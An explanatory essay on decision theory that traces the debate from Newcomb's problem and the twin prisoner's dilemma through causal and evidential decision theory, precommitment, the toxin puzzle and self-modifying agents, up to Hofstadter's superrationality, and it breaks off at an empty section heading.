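# From precommitment to timeless decision theory: how agents that reason alike were meant to coordinate

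## Newcomb's problem, the twin prisoner's dilemma and causal decision theory

Decision theory is the study of which act a rational agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. The standard answer is the act with the highest expected utility. To calculate an act's expected utility, one gives each possible outcome a number for how good it would be (its utility), multiplies that number by the probability of the outcome if the agent performs the act, and adds up the products. But "the probability of the outcome if the agent performs the act" can be read in two ways. Both readings lead to the same act in ordinary choices, but they diverge when another being can foresee the agent's choice or reasons exactly as the agent does.

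The American writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed timeless decision theory for such cases in 2009 and 2010, most fully in the monograph *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). He was responding to puzzles that philosophers had been debating since 1969, in which followers of causal decision theory, a leading theory, reliably end up worse off than people who reject it.

### Newcomb's problem

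The physicist William Newcomb invented the first of these puzzles in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published an analysis of it in 1969. A predictor with a long record of correct forecasts sets two boxes before a woman. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The predictor has already forecast her choice, and it put the million in box B if it expected her to take only that box, or left box B empty if it expected her to take both. Nothing she does now can change the contents. She knows all this and wants as much money as she can get.

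| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for two-boxing is that, whatever the predictor did, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more, as either column shows. Philosophers say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing. To press the point, Nozick asked readers of Scientific American (1974) what they would do if onlookers could see into box B from the far side. Wolfgang Schwarz, in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, turns the onlooker into a friend who has agreed to signal which choice would pay better. She will signal "both" whether box B is empty or full. The chooser knows this in advance and so may as well take both boxes without the friend's help.

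The case for one-boxing is an expected-utility calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the forecast is right, whichever choice the agent makes, and count a dollar as one unit of utility.

Expected value of one box = 1,000,000*p*

Expected value of both = 1,001,000(1 − *p*) + 1,000*p* = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*p*

The first is larger when 2,000,000*p* exceeds 1,001,000, which means *p* is above 0.5005, so the predictor needs to be only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. At 95% accuracy, the figures are $950,000 and $51,000.

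Dominance reasoning is known to fail in some cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that he will either pass the exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that he had therefore better not study. He mistakenly treats passing as settled when studying changes its probability. Many readers who wrote to Scientific American accused the two-boxer of the same mistake, because the presence of the million is not probabilistically independent of the choice. The two-boxer can answer that studying helps to cause a pass, whereas taking one box does nothing to put a million in it. The disagreement is therefore over whether a dominance argument needs probabilistic or causal independence, and the two standard theories start from opposite answers.

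### Two ways to calculate expected utility

Evidential decision theory (EDT), which Richard Jeffrey developed in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), weighs outcomes by ordinary conditional probability:

V(*a*) = Σ u(*o*) · P(*o* | *a*)

Here *a* is an act, the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, u(*o*) is the utility of *o*, and P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of *o* given that the agent performs *a*. On this theory, the best act is the one that would be the best news about the world. The sum with *p* above was an evidential calculation.

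Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act would bring about:

U(*a*) = Σ u(*o*) · P(*o* | do(*a*))

Gibbard and Harper, in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978, reprinted 1981), built CDT on counterfactuals, such as "if I were to do *a*, then *o* would happen". The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose causal graphs Yudkowsky uses to restate CDT. Philosophers have formulated CDT in several other ways, and the versions agree about Newcomb's problem.

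In a causal graph, each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly influences the second. For example, the season influences whether it rains and whether a sprinkler runs, and both rain and the sprinkler influence whether the sidewalk is wet. Suppose half of all days fall in the dry season, the sprinkler runs on 80% of dry-season days and 10% of other days, and rain falls on 10% of dry-season days and 60% of other days. Someone who *sees* the sprinkler running learns that the season is probably dry (the probability rises to 8/9) and lowers her probability of rain to about 16%. Someone who *switches it on* learns nothing about the season from doing so. We model her action by performing surgery on the graph, which means setting the sprinkler node to "on", deleting the arrow from the season to the sprinkler, leaving every other arrow alone, and recalculating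 what lies downstream. The sidewalk gets wet, but the probability of rain stays at its original 35%.

In Newcomb's problem the part of the season falls to the chooser's state of mind at the time of the forecast. One arrow runs from it to the forecast and on to the contents of box B; another runs from it to her choice. Conditioning on the choice, as EDT does, lets information travel back up the second arrow and down the first, so that one-boxing becomes evidence of a million. Surgery on the choice deletes the second arrow. Let *q* be her probability, before she chooses, that the million is there. Then

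U(one box) = 1,000,000*q*

U(both boxes) = 1,000,000*q* + 1,000

and no value of *q* makes the first line larger. Nor does it help to make the predictor infallible, because *p* has dropped out of the calculation.

### Chewing gum and the tickle defence

EDT collects the million, so why not simply adopt it? Much of the philosophers' case against it rests on problems in which an act is a symptom of something bad and does nothing to cause it. The standard specimen is Solomon's problem, which Yudkowsky tells as a story about chewing gum. People who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who don't. A second study then turns up a gene that makes people prone both to abscesses and to chewing gum, while the gum itself gives a little protection:

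| Death rate from abscesses | Gene present | Gene absent |
|---|---|---|
| Chews gum | 89% | 8% |
| Does not chew | 99% | 11% |

With or without the gene, one is better off chewing. Suppose that half of all people chew, and that nine in ten chewers carry the gene, compared with one in ten non-chewers. An evidential agent who knows only this calculates a death rate of about 81% conditional on chewing and about 20% conditional on abstaining, and so gives up gum. A causal agent cuts the arrow from the gene to the chewing, which keeps the probability of having the gene at one half either way. This agent calculates a death rate of 48.5% for chewing and 55% for abstaining, and so chews. The causal agent seems plainly right here, because giving up gum would be evidence that one lacks the gene but would not help one's throat. Jeffrey himself, in the chapter *Decision*, treated cases in which acts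 are mere symptoms as an apparent difficulty that his theory had to answer.

The evidential theorist's usual answer is the "tickle" defence. The gene has to make people chew somehow, presumably by giving them a craving. An agent can notice the craving before she acts, and once she has, chewing gives her no further evidence about whether she has the gene. She is better off chewing at any given probability of having it, so EDT recommends chewing, as CDT does.

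Some common causes don't produce a feeling one can notice, so Ellery Eells proposed a more general "metatickle", which Huttegger (2023) examines in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. Eells argued that any common cause must affect a rational agent's choice through her beliefs and desires, which she can know by reflection. This requires a great deal of self-knowledge, and Brian Skyrms showed that even an agent who has it may not reach the causal answer. In his model of deliberation, an evidential agent facing Newcomb's problem can settle into a state in which she is still nearly certain to take only one box. In Huttegger's model, evidential and causal decision theory agree more often, though not always.

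The defence has a more awkward consequence for evidential theorists who want to win the million, because if it works for the gum problem, it also works for Newcomb's problem. An agent who knows her own beliefs and desires well enough learns nothing about box B from her choice, so she takes both boxes. Justifying both chewing the gum and taking only box B requires some other argument, and Yudkowsky wanted a new theory that would recommend both.

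### The prisoner's dilemma between copies

The conflict in Newcomb's problem also arises between two ordinary people, without a fantastical predictor. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. The table below shows one player's payoffs, and the other player's table is the same.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| I cooperate | 3 | 0 |
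| I defect | 5 | 1 |

Defection dominates because it yields 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. If both players follow this reasoning, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the partner is an atom-for-atom copy of the player, and the two are in identical rooms with identical instructions. If they decide by the same process from the same starting point, with no randomness, they will make the same choice, so the payoffs 5 and 0 will never occur. Should a player then cooperate?

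The calculation has the same form as in Newcomb's problem. Let *s* be the probability that the partner makes the same choice as the agent. The evidential value of cooperating is 3*s* and that of defecting is 5(1 − *s*) + *s*, or 5 − 4*s*, so an evidential agent cooperates when *s* is above 5/7, roughly 0.71. Against an exact copy, *s* is 1, so she expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. A causal agent treats her choice as an intervention that has no effect on the partner's act. If *q* is her probability that the partner cooperates, she expects 3*q* from cooperating and 1 + 4*q* from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 + *q*, whatever the value of *q*. She defects, her copy defects for the same reason, and each gets 1.

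Several people had noticed that the two puzzles are related. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) went further and argued that the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. He adjusts the payoffs so that each prisoner may take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the *other* leaves his thousand. Each prisoner can therefore take a thousand, and nothing he does now affects whether he gets the million. Both points also hold in Newcomb's problem, which differs only in that the million depends on a prediction that the agent himself will leave the thousand.

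Lewis then argues that the problem doesn't need a forecast before the choice, or any forecast at all. Putting the forecast first is only a convenient way to ensure that the choice doesn't affect it. The million need only depend on some process that *could* have been used to predict what the agent does. The best such process is simulation, which means building a replica of the agent, putting it in a replica of the agent's situation, and seeing whether it takes its thousand. The easiest replica to find, though a rough one, is another person in the same situation, namely the other prisoner.

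Lewis's threshold for how accurate the replica must be is (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million, which gives the same 0.5005 as before. He admits that if the partner is less like oneself than that, both theories favour defection and the puzzle disappears. The game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 produces the same conflict between the two ways of calculating. It differs from his table in that defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, where Lewis has a constant $1,000, and the required likeness is much higher.

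Lewis's replicas introduce the idea of an *instance* of an agent, which timeless decision theory relies on throughout. An instance is one physical occurrence of the agent's decision process. The original and the duplicate are two instances, and if a predictor simulates them to make a forecast, the simulation is an instance as well. Lewis was willing to count even a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. An agent's *epistemic state* is everything it knows and believes at the moment of decision. The twins in their identical rooms share an epistemic state, so neither can tell whether she is the original. If one room is painted red and the other blue, the twins are still instances of one decision process, but each now knows something the other does not. They are no longer guaranteed to choose alike, because the process could in principle give one output for red and another for blue.

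### "Why aren't you rich?"

Lewis held that one should defect even against a perfect replica, and take both boxes however good the predictor is. Opponents taunt, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", which Lewis took as the title of a later paper. One-boxers get millions while two-boxers get thousands, and likewise twins who cooperate get 3 each while twins who defect get 1 each.

Gibbard and Harper had already given the causal theorist's answer. If someone is good at predicting behaviour and pays handsomely for predicted irrationality, irrational people will do well, but their success isn't evidence of what is rational. Lewis adds in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that the two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because it wasn't there when they chose. Schwarz compares this to air travel, where people in business class are on average richer than people in economy, but buying the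 more expensive ticket won't make anyone rich. The one-boxer took $1,000,000 when she could have had $1,001,000, while the two-boxer took $1,000 when the alternative was nothing.

It is a good answer, but Lewis did not think it should convert anybody. He asked whether a predictor could instead enrich whoever makes the choice that EDT condemns, and concluded that it could not. Once the predictor credibly announces that policy, making the condemned choice becomes excellent news, so EDT favours it and no longer condemns it. An evidential theorist can therefore never expect, when she chooses, that the act she considers irrational will be the one associated with riches. She can consistently keep treating the two-boxer's poverty as a sign of error, and the causal theorist can consistently keep dismissing it. Lewis, with some regret, called this a standoff.

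Later writers have continued the debate. In Gallow's dialogue *Riches and Rationality*, a one-boxer is reminded that a lucky two-boxer can win more than any one-boxer, and replies that the fair comparison is between average winnings over many plays. *Two-boxing is irrational* contains a different argument, that someone who has decided to take both boxes, and so expects only a thousand, can name no aim that the decision serves except getting more than she *would have* got by taking one. A causal theorist will say that this is the right aim. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 39% favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one.

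The twin dilemma is a harder case for causal decision theory than Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, the causal agent can blame her smaller payoff on a predictor who rewards irrational people. In the twin dilemma, she gets 1 instead of 3 because her partner reasons just as she does, and she must regard that partner as perfectly rational. She can still say, following Lewis, that her partner would have defected whatever she did. But it is odd for a theory of rational choice that its followers do badly merely by meeting one another.

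As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, a causal theorist who wants the million can agree that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box while a change in her character can still affect the forecast, but still maintain that the act of one-boxing is irrational when the time comes to choose.

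## Precommitment: deciding before the predictor looks

To precommit is to bind oneself now to a later act, so that the later self cannot reconsider. A causal agent who hears about Newcomb's problem early enough should do exactly that. Suppose the predictor will scan her brain at noon, and at eleven a friend offers her a device that will force her to take only box B when the boxes arrive. The scan will detect the device. An arrow therefore runs from her decision at eleven to the forecast and on to the contents of box B. Surgery on her decision leaves that arrow in place. Let *p* again be the probability that the forecast is right. If she refuses the device, she knows she will end up taking both boxes, so

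U(bind) = 1,000,000*p*

U(stay free) = 1,000,000(1 − *p*) + 1,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*p*

An evidential agent standing in front of the boxes calculates the same two sums, but here the sums measure what the decision at eleven would cause. If the predictor is 95% accurate, she should be willing to pay up to $899,000 for the device. Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that someone who can commit to taking one box at this stage should do so.

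If the scan happens at ten o'clock instead and nothing else changes, the predictor may still foresee whether she will accept the device, but her decision at eleven cannot affect a forecast that already exists. She therefore makes the same causal calculation that she would make in front of the boxes. Binding herself costs $1,000, however likely the million is to be there, so she refuses the device. An accurate predictor will have foreseen the refusal and left box B empty.

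### Ropes, bridges and the toxin puzzle

Economists wrote about precommitment before anyone had published on Newcomb's problem. In the mid-1950s Robert Strotz studied consumers who expect their later selves to be short-sighted and want to hold them to today's plans. He took his epigraph from the story of Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens. Thomas Schelling studied precommitment as a bargaining tactic. A general who burns the bridges behind his army can no longer retreat, which makes his threat to stand and fight believable.

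Newcomb's problem resembles Schelling's case more than Strotz's, because binding yourself helps by changing what somebody else does. Ulysses binds himself because the Sirens will ruin his judgement, but the causal agent's judgement remains sound. She wants the same money as before and has learned nothing surprising, yet CDT recommends one box at eleven and both boxes when they arrive.

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka asked what happens when agents have no way to bind themselves in advance. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which will be in your account hours before then. Kavka ruled out hypnosis and hiring someone to punish you if you back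 out. But by tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink. You know this tonight, and Kavka held that you cannot intend to do what you know you will have no reason to do. The intention plays the same role as the disposition to one-box in Newcomb's problem, because the reward depends on having it, and acting on it only makes you worse off.

David Gauthier disagreed with Kavka. He held that the rational act tomorrow is the one that makes your life go best among the acts compatible with a commitment you have sincerely made. He concluded that you can form the intention and should then drink the toxin.

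He had defended a similar view of cooperation in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). A "straightforward maximizer" performs whichever act pays best in the circumstances. A "constrained maximizer" cooperates with people she expects to cooperate in return and defects against everyone else. To see when constraint pays, take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose that half the population is of each type. Let *g* be the probability that two constrained maximizers recognise each other, and *d* the probability that a straightforward maximizer deceives a constrained one. In all other encounters both players defect and get 1. The average payoffs are then

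Constrained: 1 + *g* − *d*/2

Straightforward: 1 + 2*d*

Constrained maximizers do better than straightforward ones if *g* is more than two and a half times *d*. With *g* at 0.8 and *d* at 0.2, for instance, they average 1.7 and straightforward maximizers average 1.4. People therefore have to read one another fairly well, though not perfectly, for constraint to be the better policy.

A causal theorist can accept all this arithmetic and still reject Gauthier's conclusion. That conclusion also depends on the premise that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. The causal theorist denies this premise here, as she does for one-boxing.

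### McClennen and the price of a rope

The philosopher Edward McClennen made a different objection, that binding uses up resources. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* takes up McClennen's example, a game between two players, here called Ann and Bob. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Bob keeps faith | Bob exploits her |
|---|---|---|
| Ann trusts Bob | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Ann holds back | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

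Whatever Ann does, Bob gains 1 by exploiting her. Ann can see this and holds back, so they get 2 each, although both would prefer the top left cell, where Ann gets 4 and Bob gets 3. If Bob buys a device for 0.2 that forces him to keep faith, Ann can safely trust him and he ends up with 2.8.

McClennen calls Bob's approach "sophisticated choice". A sophisticated chooser predicts what he will do later, treats that prediction as a fact about the world, and gives up some of his payoff to protect against his later choice if doing so is worthwhile. A resolute chooser settles on the best plan and then carries it out because it is his plan. If Ann can tell that Bob is resolute, she trusts him and he keeps the full 3. If Bob is sophisticated instead, he loses 0.2 and nobody gains it.

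Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, gives a reason to distinguish resolve from binding oneself. On this account, a past decision has rational authority over later conduct but doesn't set off a mechanism that takes the person over. Someone who acts on yesterday's decision remains in rational control today. Schwarz, by contrast, describes binding as turning one's future self into an automaton that no longer decides anything.

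That difference is awkward for a causal theorist who wants to use McClennen's idea. A participant in the online discussion *Is CDT with precommitment enough* points out that listening to your past self once you are in front of the boxes has no causal influence on what they contain. A causal agent who made a firm resolution last week will therefore drop it and take both boxes. She can bind herself with an external constraint if one is available, but her theory gives her no reason to be resolute.

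### Spohn's causal case for one box

Wolfgang Spohn thought CDT could do better than this. He had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, but he had come to find the standard reply, that irrationality is being rewarded, self-pitying. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that causal theorists have drawn the wrong graph. They treat the act as what the agent sets directly and leave out the decision that causes it. He adds a node for the decision, meaning the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention.

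In Spohn's version of the toxin puzzle, the prize is $10,000 and a brain scanner reads your intention at midnight. If you make up your mind before then, your decision causes both the scanner's reading and your drinking the next day. An ordinary causal reasoner therefore compares $10,000 and some hours of sickness with nothing, and decides to drink. For Spohn, being decided includes refusing to reopen the question. You therefore cannot choose the reading without the drinking, and you drink the toxin at noon.

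The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem. If the decision to take one box causes both the forecast and the act, a causal agent should decide to take one box.

Spohn argues that this differs from EDT, using a smoking version of the gum problem. If a gene causes both the desire to smoke and lung cancer, he says that a person with the desire should go ahead and smoke. But if the desire itself causes the cancer, by some route other than smoking, then a rational person should not have the desire, and so should not smoke. He counts a correlation between act and outcome as relevant only when the agent's own decision is the common cause of both.

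The argument is stronger for the toxin than for the boxes because the billionaire asks for an early decision, whereas Newcomb's chooser typically hears about the boxes only when they are in front of her, after the forecast has been made. Spohn answers that she may have been committed to one box all along, simply by being rational, and that her deliberation uncovers this commitment, much as people can have a settled opinion about polar bears in Africa for years without ever considering the matter. He admits that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account. It does seem weak, because uncovering a commitment is different from making one. If the chooser finds no such commitment in herself, she has no way in Spohn's graph to create it in time, and she is in the same position as the agent whom the predictor scanned at ten. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to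 Spohn, also arrives at one-boxing, but by adding non-causal knowledge to the causal model.

### Precommitment as a test

Yudkowsky also uses precommitment to distinguish problems that look alike. Newcomb's problem and the chewing-gum problem both contain a common cause, but they differ in what a causal agent would want to commit to in advance. In Newcomb's problem, before the predictor scans her, she would want to commit to taking only one box. In the chewing-gum problem, she would not want to commit to giving up gum, because no commitment can change her genes, and if she committed to anything, it would be to chewing.

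However, the gene has been present since birth and might influence the vow as well as the chewing. Yudkowsky's "Newcomb's Soda" avoids this problem by replacing the gene with a soda. An experimenter gives each subject one of two sodas, chosen at random with equal probability. Chocolate Soda produces a wholly unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and Vanilla Soda does the same for vanilla. Each subject then chooses one ice cream. Everyone who drank Chocolate Soda receives $1,000,000, whatever they eat, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who chose chocolate had drunk Chocolate Soda, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk Vanilla Soda.

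An evidential agent standing in front of the ice cream calculates

V(chocolate) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000

V(vanilla) = 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 101,000

and eats chocolate. She can't use the tickle defence, because the soda produces no craving that she could notice. Now ask her the day before, when the soda is still in the bottle. If she binds herself to one flavour, the soda will have no influence on what she eats, so her choice will be no evidence about which soda she drank:

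V(bind to vanilla) = 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 501,000

V(bind to chocolate) = 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000

She would pay up to $1,000 to stop herself from making the choice that, a day later, will look $799,000 better to her. The causal agent prefers vanilla at both times.

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) discusses Frank Arntzenius's baseball bets, which set the same kind of trap for evidential agents. The Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox in each of ten games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. If she hears that she will win, a bet on the Red Sox pays more, and if she hears that she will lose, it loses less. An evidential agent therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and can expect to lose about $7 over the series. A causal agent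 ignores the announcements, bets on the Yankees and can expect to make about $7. Before the announcements begin, the evidential agent would want to bind herself to betting on the Yankees.

A follower of CDT wants protection against her own later choice in Newcomb's problem, and a follower of EDT wants it in the soda and baseball problems. Yudkowsky wanted a theory by which the agent picks one box and vanilla ice cream in the moment, as she would have wished beforehand, without having to bind herself. The test won't persuade a committed two-boxer, who already separates useful dispositions from rational acts. It also gives a clear answer only where the binding comes before the common cause.

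### What a self-modifying causal agent becomes

An agent that can rewrite its own decision procedure, as a computer program might, can commit itself on many decisions at once. Yudkowsky considers a causal agent of this kind that expects to meet Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is perfect and has not yet examined the agent, the agent expects $1,000,000 if it turns itself into a one-boxer and $1,000 if it stays as it is, so it rewrites itself.

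What does it turn into? One might expect an agent that takes one box whenever a reliable predictor offers the boxes. But a causal agent judges every clause of the new program by what writing that clause will cause. Suppose it rewrites itself at seven in the morning. For predictors who examine it later, the clause "take one box" puts a million in the box. For a predictor who examined it at 6:59, the clause can't put anything in the box and merely gives up $1,000. The agent therefore writes an exception for such cases. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the resulting agent, which behaves as follows when the forecast is accurate:

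| Basis of the forecast | Modified agent takes | It receives |
|---|---|---|
| A scan made after seven | One box | $1,000,000 |
| A scan made before seven | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| A calculation made after seven from a scan made before seven | Both boxes | $1,000 |

The new agent takes one box only if the modification causally affected the forecast. As the last row shows, this matters more than when the forecast was made. Any agents it builds will inherit seven o'clock that morning as the dividing line, however much later they live.

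A good predictor scanning at 6:59 would have foreseen the rewriting, so an agent that left the exception out for this reason would get the million. But it would be treating its choice at seven as if it settled what the scanner had found at 6:59, an inference CDT forbids. An agent willing to make that inference would not have needed to rewrite itself.

The outcome of the twin dilemma also depends on whether the agent is copied before or after it rewrites itself at seven. If somebody copies it at 7:01 and puts the copies in identical rooms, both run a program written with such cases in mind, so they cooperate and get 3 each. If somebody copies it at 6:59 and each copy then rewrites itself at seven, neither rewrite causes the other. Both programs therefore contain the exception, and the copies defect and get 1 each, even though they are as alike as the other pair.

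CDT with self-modification is enough by the causal standard. The modified agent secures every gain that its rewriting could cause, and wherever a one-boxer would have done better, a causal theorist will say that the million was never available. By the standard of average winnings, it falls short whenever the relevant correlation is older than the modification or arose independently of it. Self-modification therefore does not help strangers who happen to reason alike. Moving the commitment earlier does not solve every problem either. *Why isn't the following decision theory optimal*, another online discussion, considers an agent that always does what a causal agent would have wished to precommit to before the beginning of the universe. One participant objects that two programmers too far apart to exchange any signal could still write agents whose decision algorithms are logically correlated.

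CDT also lacks reflective consistency, which a decision theory has if its followers would not choose to replace it with another. A causal theorist might reply that no theory could have this property in every situation. Yudkowsky himself discusses a predictor who rewards agents for choosing by alphabetical order, whichever option that selects. Any agent that could rewrite itself would become an alphabetical chooser if the prize were large enough, and this would be no evidence about the merits of its old theory. He answers that the predictor in Newcomb's problem cares only about the choice, and fills the box for anyone who will take one box, whatever their reason. An agent could therefore win by choosing differently, without replacing its way of reasoning with one that somebody happens to reward.

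### Is the missing rope an excuse?

Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne drew a more forgiving conclusion in 2004. In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one, ever faster, within two minutes. Eating the whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces she will be expelled from Eden and lose 10. No single piece makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so she does better to accept each offer. She takes them all and ends up at −9. If she could bind herself, she would stop after some finite number of pieces and stay in Eden. They concluded that Eve's decision theory is fine and that she merely lacks the ability to bind herself. The general claim, which Meacham calls the Binding Principle, is that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory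 if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

He first separates two meanings of "binding". It can mean that the agent has extra options, each of which leads directly to the outcome of some plan, or that she has the willpower to stick to whatever plan she adopts. Only the extra options help an orthodox agent. Willpower lets her stick to her plans, but if she follows CDT faithfully, she will never carry out a plan that CDT rules out when the time comes to act.

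Meacham rejects the principle. To say that Eve would have been all right with a rope is to say that she would have been all right in some other situation, which does nothing for her in this one. The excuse would be a good one if no theory could save her without a rope, but some theories can. He constructs one, "cohesive decision theory", which tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do at the outset. It ranks strategies, meaning rules that assign an act to every decision problem the agent might face, by

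CoEU(*S*) = Σ ic(*w* : *S*) · iu(*w*)

where the sum runs over possible worlds *w*, iu(*w*) is the utility she initially gave to *w*, and ic(*w* : *S*) is her initial probability for *w* on the supposition that she follows *S*. Either an evidential or a causal reading of that supposition will do. The agent needs no earlier plan and no special willpower, in contrast to the proposals of Gauthier and McClennen. She only has to work out now what she would have chosen then.

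Meacham himself lists problems with the theory. Cohesive decision theory implies that an alcoholic should go to a bar, because his best strategy is to go, enjoy the company and stay sober, even though he will probably drink if he goes. It is also unclear which probabilities count as "initial". The ones a person happened to have first in life seem an arbitrary choice, and Meacham prefers those she ought to have had with no evidence.

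### Too late to bind, and too much to foresee

Meacham describes a case in which precommitment fails because the predictor makes the forecast before the agent is born. No binding device can causally influence that forecast, so a causal agent still takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The case also weakens the Binding Principle as a defence of CDT. If evidential and causal agents can both bind themselves, evidential agents avoid their losses on the baseball bets, but causal agents still get only $1,000 in this version of Newcomb's problem. The causal reading of cohesive decision theory doesn't help them either, since no strategy they could follow affects a forecast made before they were born.

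Someone who first hears of Newcomb's problem when the boxes are already in front of her is also too late to precommit. So are the twins, if they learn about their dilemma only after the experimenter has put them in separate rooms.

Precommitment also fails when an agent exists early enough to precommit but has not foreseen what she will face. A device that makes her take one box does not help her in the toxin puzzle. She would also be unlikely to prepare for a driver who rescues only travellers who will pay him afterwards (Parfit's hitchhiker), or for a predictor who asks for money after a coin toss has gone against her (the counterfactual mugging). The number of situations a complete plan must cover doubles with each yes-or-no fact that affects the right act, reaching 1,048,576 with twenty such facts. Any mistake in the plan is permanent. A contributor to *Is CDT with precommitment enough*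 warns that a truly binding commitment stays in force even when unexpected information strongly favours breaking it, and also fears ruinous commitment races, in which each bargainer hurries to bind itself first.

An agent can avoid listing every contingency by precommitting to a general rule that covers them all. In the dialogue *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a speaker proposes a "generalized precommitment" always to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to, and admits that what this means still has to be worked out. But an agent who follows this rule has to work out what her earlier self would have wanted each time a problem arises, and if she can do that and act on the answer, it is hard to see what precommitting adds. Yudkowsky imagines an agent called Gloria who takes one box without having precommitted to anything and without any warning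 that she would face the boxes.

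## Choosing for everyone who reasons the same way: Hofstadter and Drescher

Long before Yudkowsky wrote about Gloria, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that players in a prisoner's dilemma can cooperate without binding themselves if they reason alike. Each should make the choice she wants all of them to make. He developed the idea in his Scientific American column in 1983, tested it on twenty friends, and reprinted the results in *Metamagical Themas* (1985).

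### Twenty letters

He asked each friend for a single choice, cooperate or defect, which would serve as that person's move against each of the other nineteen. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, in real dollars. Each player would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected, while a lone defector would get $95. He told the players not to consult anyone and to try to make as much money as possible, rather than to beat the others.

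Fourteen defected and six cooperated. Each defector received $43 (six times $5 plus thirteen times $1) and each cooperator $15.

Hofstadter had hoped that everyone would cooperate, and he complained that even the cooperators had the wrong reasons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be swindled into buying the Brooklyn Bridge than be the swindler. Another friend did not want an international journal to record him as a defector, and a third tossed a coin. Scott Buresh defected, but his reasoning came closer to what Hofstadter had in mind. He assumed that the others were thinking the same way he was, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and very accurately predicted six or seven cooperators. He then worked out that defecting against such a group would pay about three times as much as cooperating, and defected. Until then he had used himself as a sample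 of the others, but he did not treat his final decision as evidence of theirs.

### Superrationality

Hofstadter starts from the claim that a valid argument must convince every rational thinker. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. If reason also determines what to do in his game, all rational players will make the same choice, and the only possible results are twenty cooperators or twenty defectors. A player who sees this will cooperate, because each player gets $57 if everyone cooperates and $19 if everyone defects.

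Hofstadter thought she should do so even if the others' sealed answers were already on the table. Changing her mind would not change the letters in the envelopes, but it should change which letters she expects to find there. Likewise, a child who corrects an answer from 49 to 39 comes to expect 39 in the other children's envelopes.

He called players who reason this way *superrational*. The definition is recursive, because superrational players take into account that they belong to a group of superrational players. Each must be rational, rely on the others to be rational, rely on them to rely on everyone else, and so on. They must also face the same situation, since the same reasoning can give different answers to different problems. As Fourny (2017) explains, a superrational player considers only the diagonal of the two-player payoff table, where both players make the same choice. The result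 need not be a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, in which no player could do better by changing only her own act. Mutual cooperation isn't one, because either player could raise her payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting.

Superrational players can also randomise. If both players in the two-person game cooperate with probability *p*, each expects 1 + 3*p* − *p*², which is highest when *p* is 1, so here they always cooperate. Randomising matters in what Hofstadter calls the Platonia dilemma. A trillionaire offers to pay one of twenty people a billion dollars, but only if exactly one of them sends a telegram to claim it. Nobody wins if all twenty send a telegram or if none do. Their best common rule is for each to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if one particular face comes up, which gives each a 1.9% chance of the money.

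A player whose die tells her to stay silent has no chance of winning. Hofstadter replies that a genuine decision to obey the die includes obeying it when the roll is bad. But symmetry alone won't stop her from rolling again. If everyone with a bad roll rolls once more, her chance rises from zero to about 0.7%. Yet if all the players expect from the outset to do this, each player's initial chance falls to about 1.4%. So superrationality removes the need for binding commitments in the prisoner's dilemma, but in this game the players still need something like McClennen's resolve.

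### How much likeness does it take?

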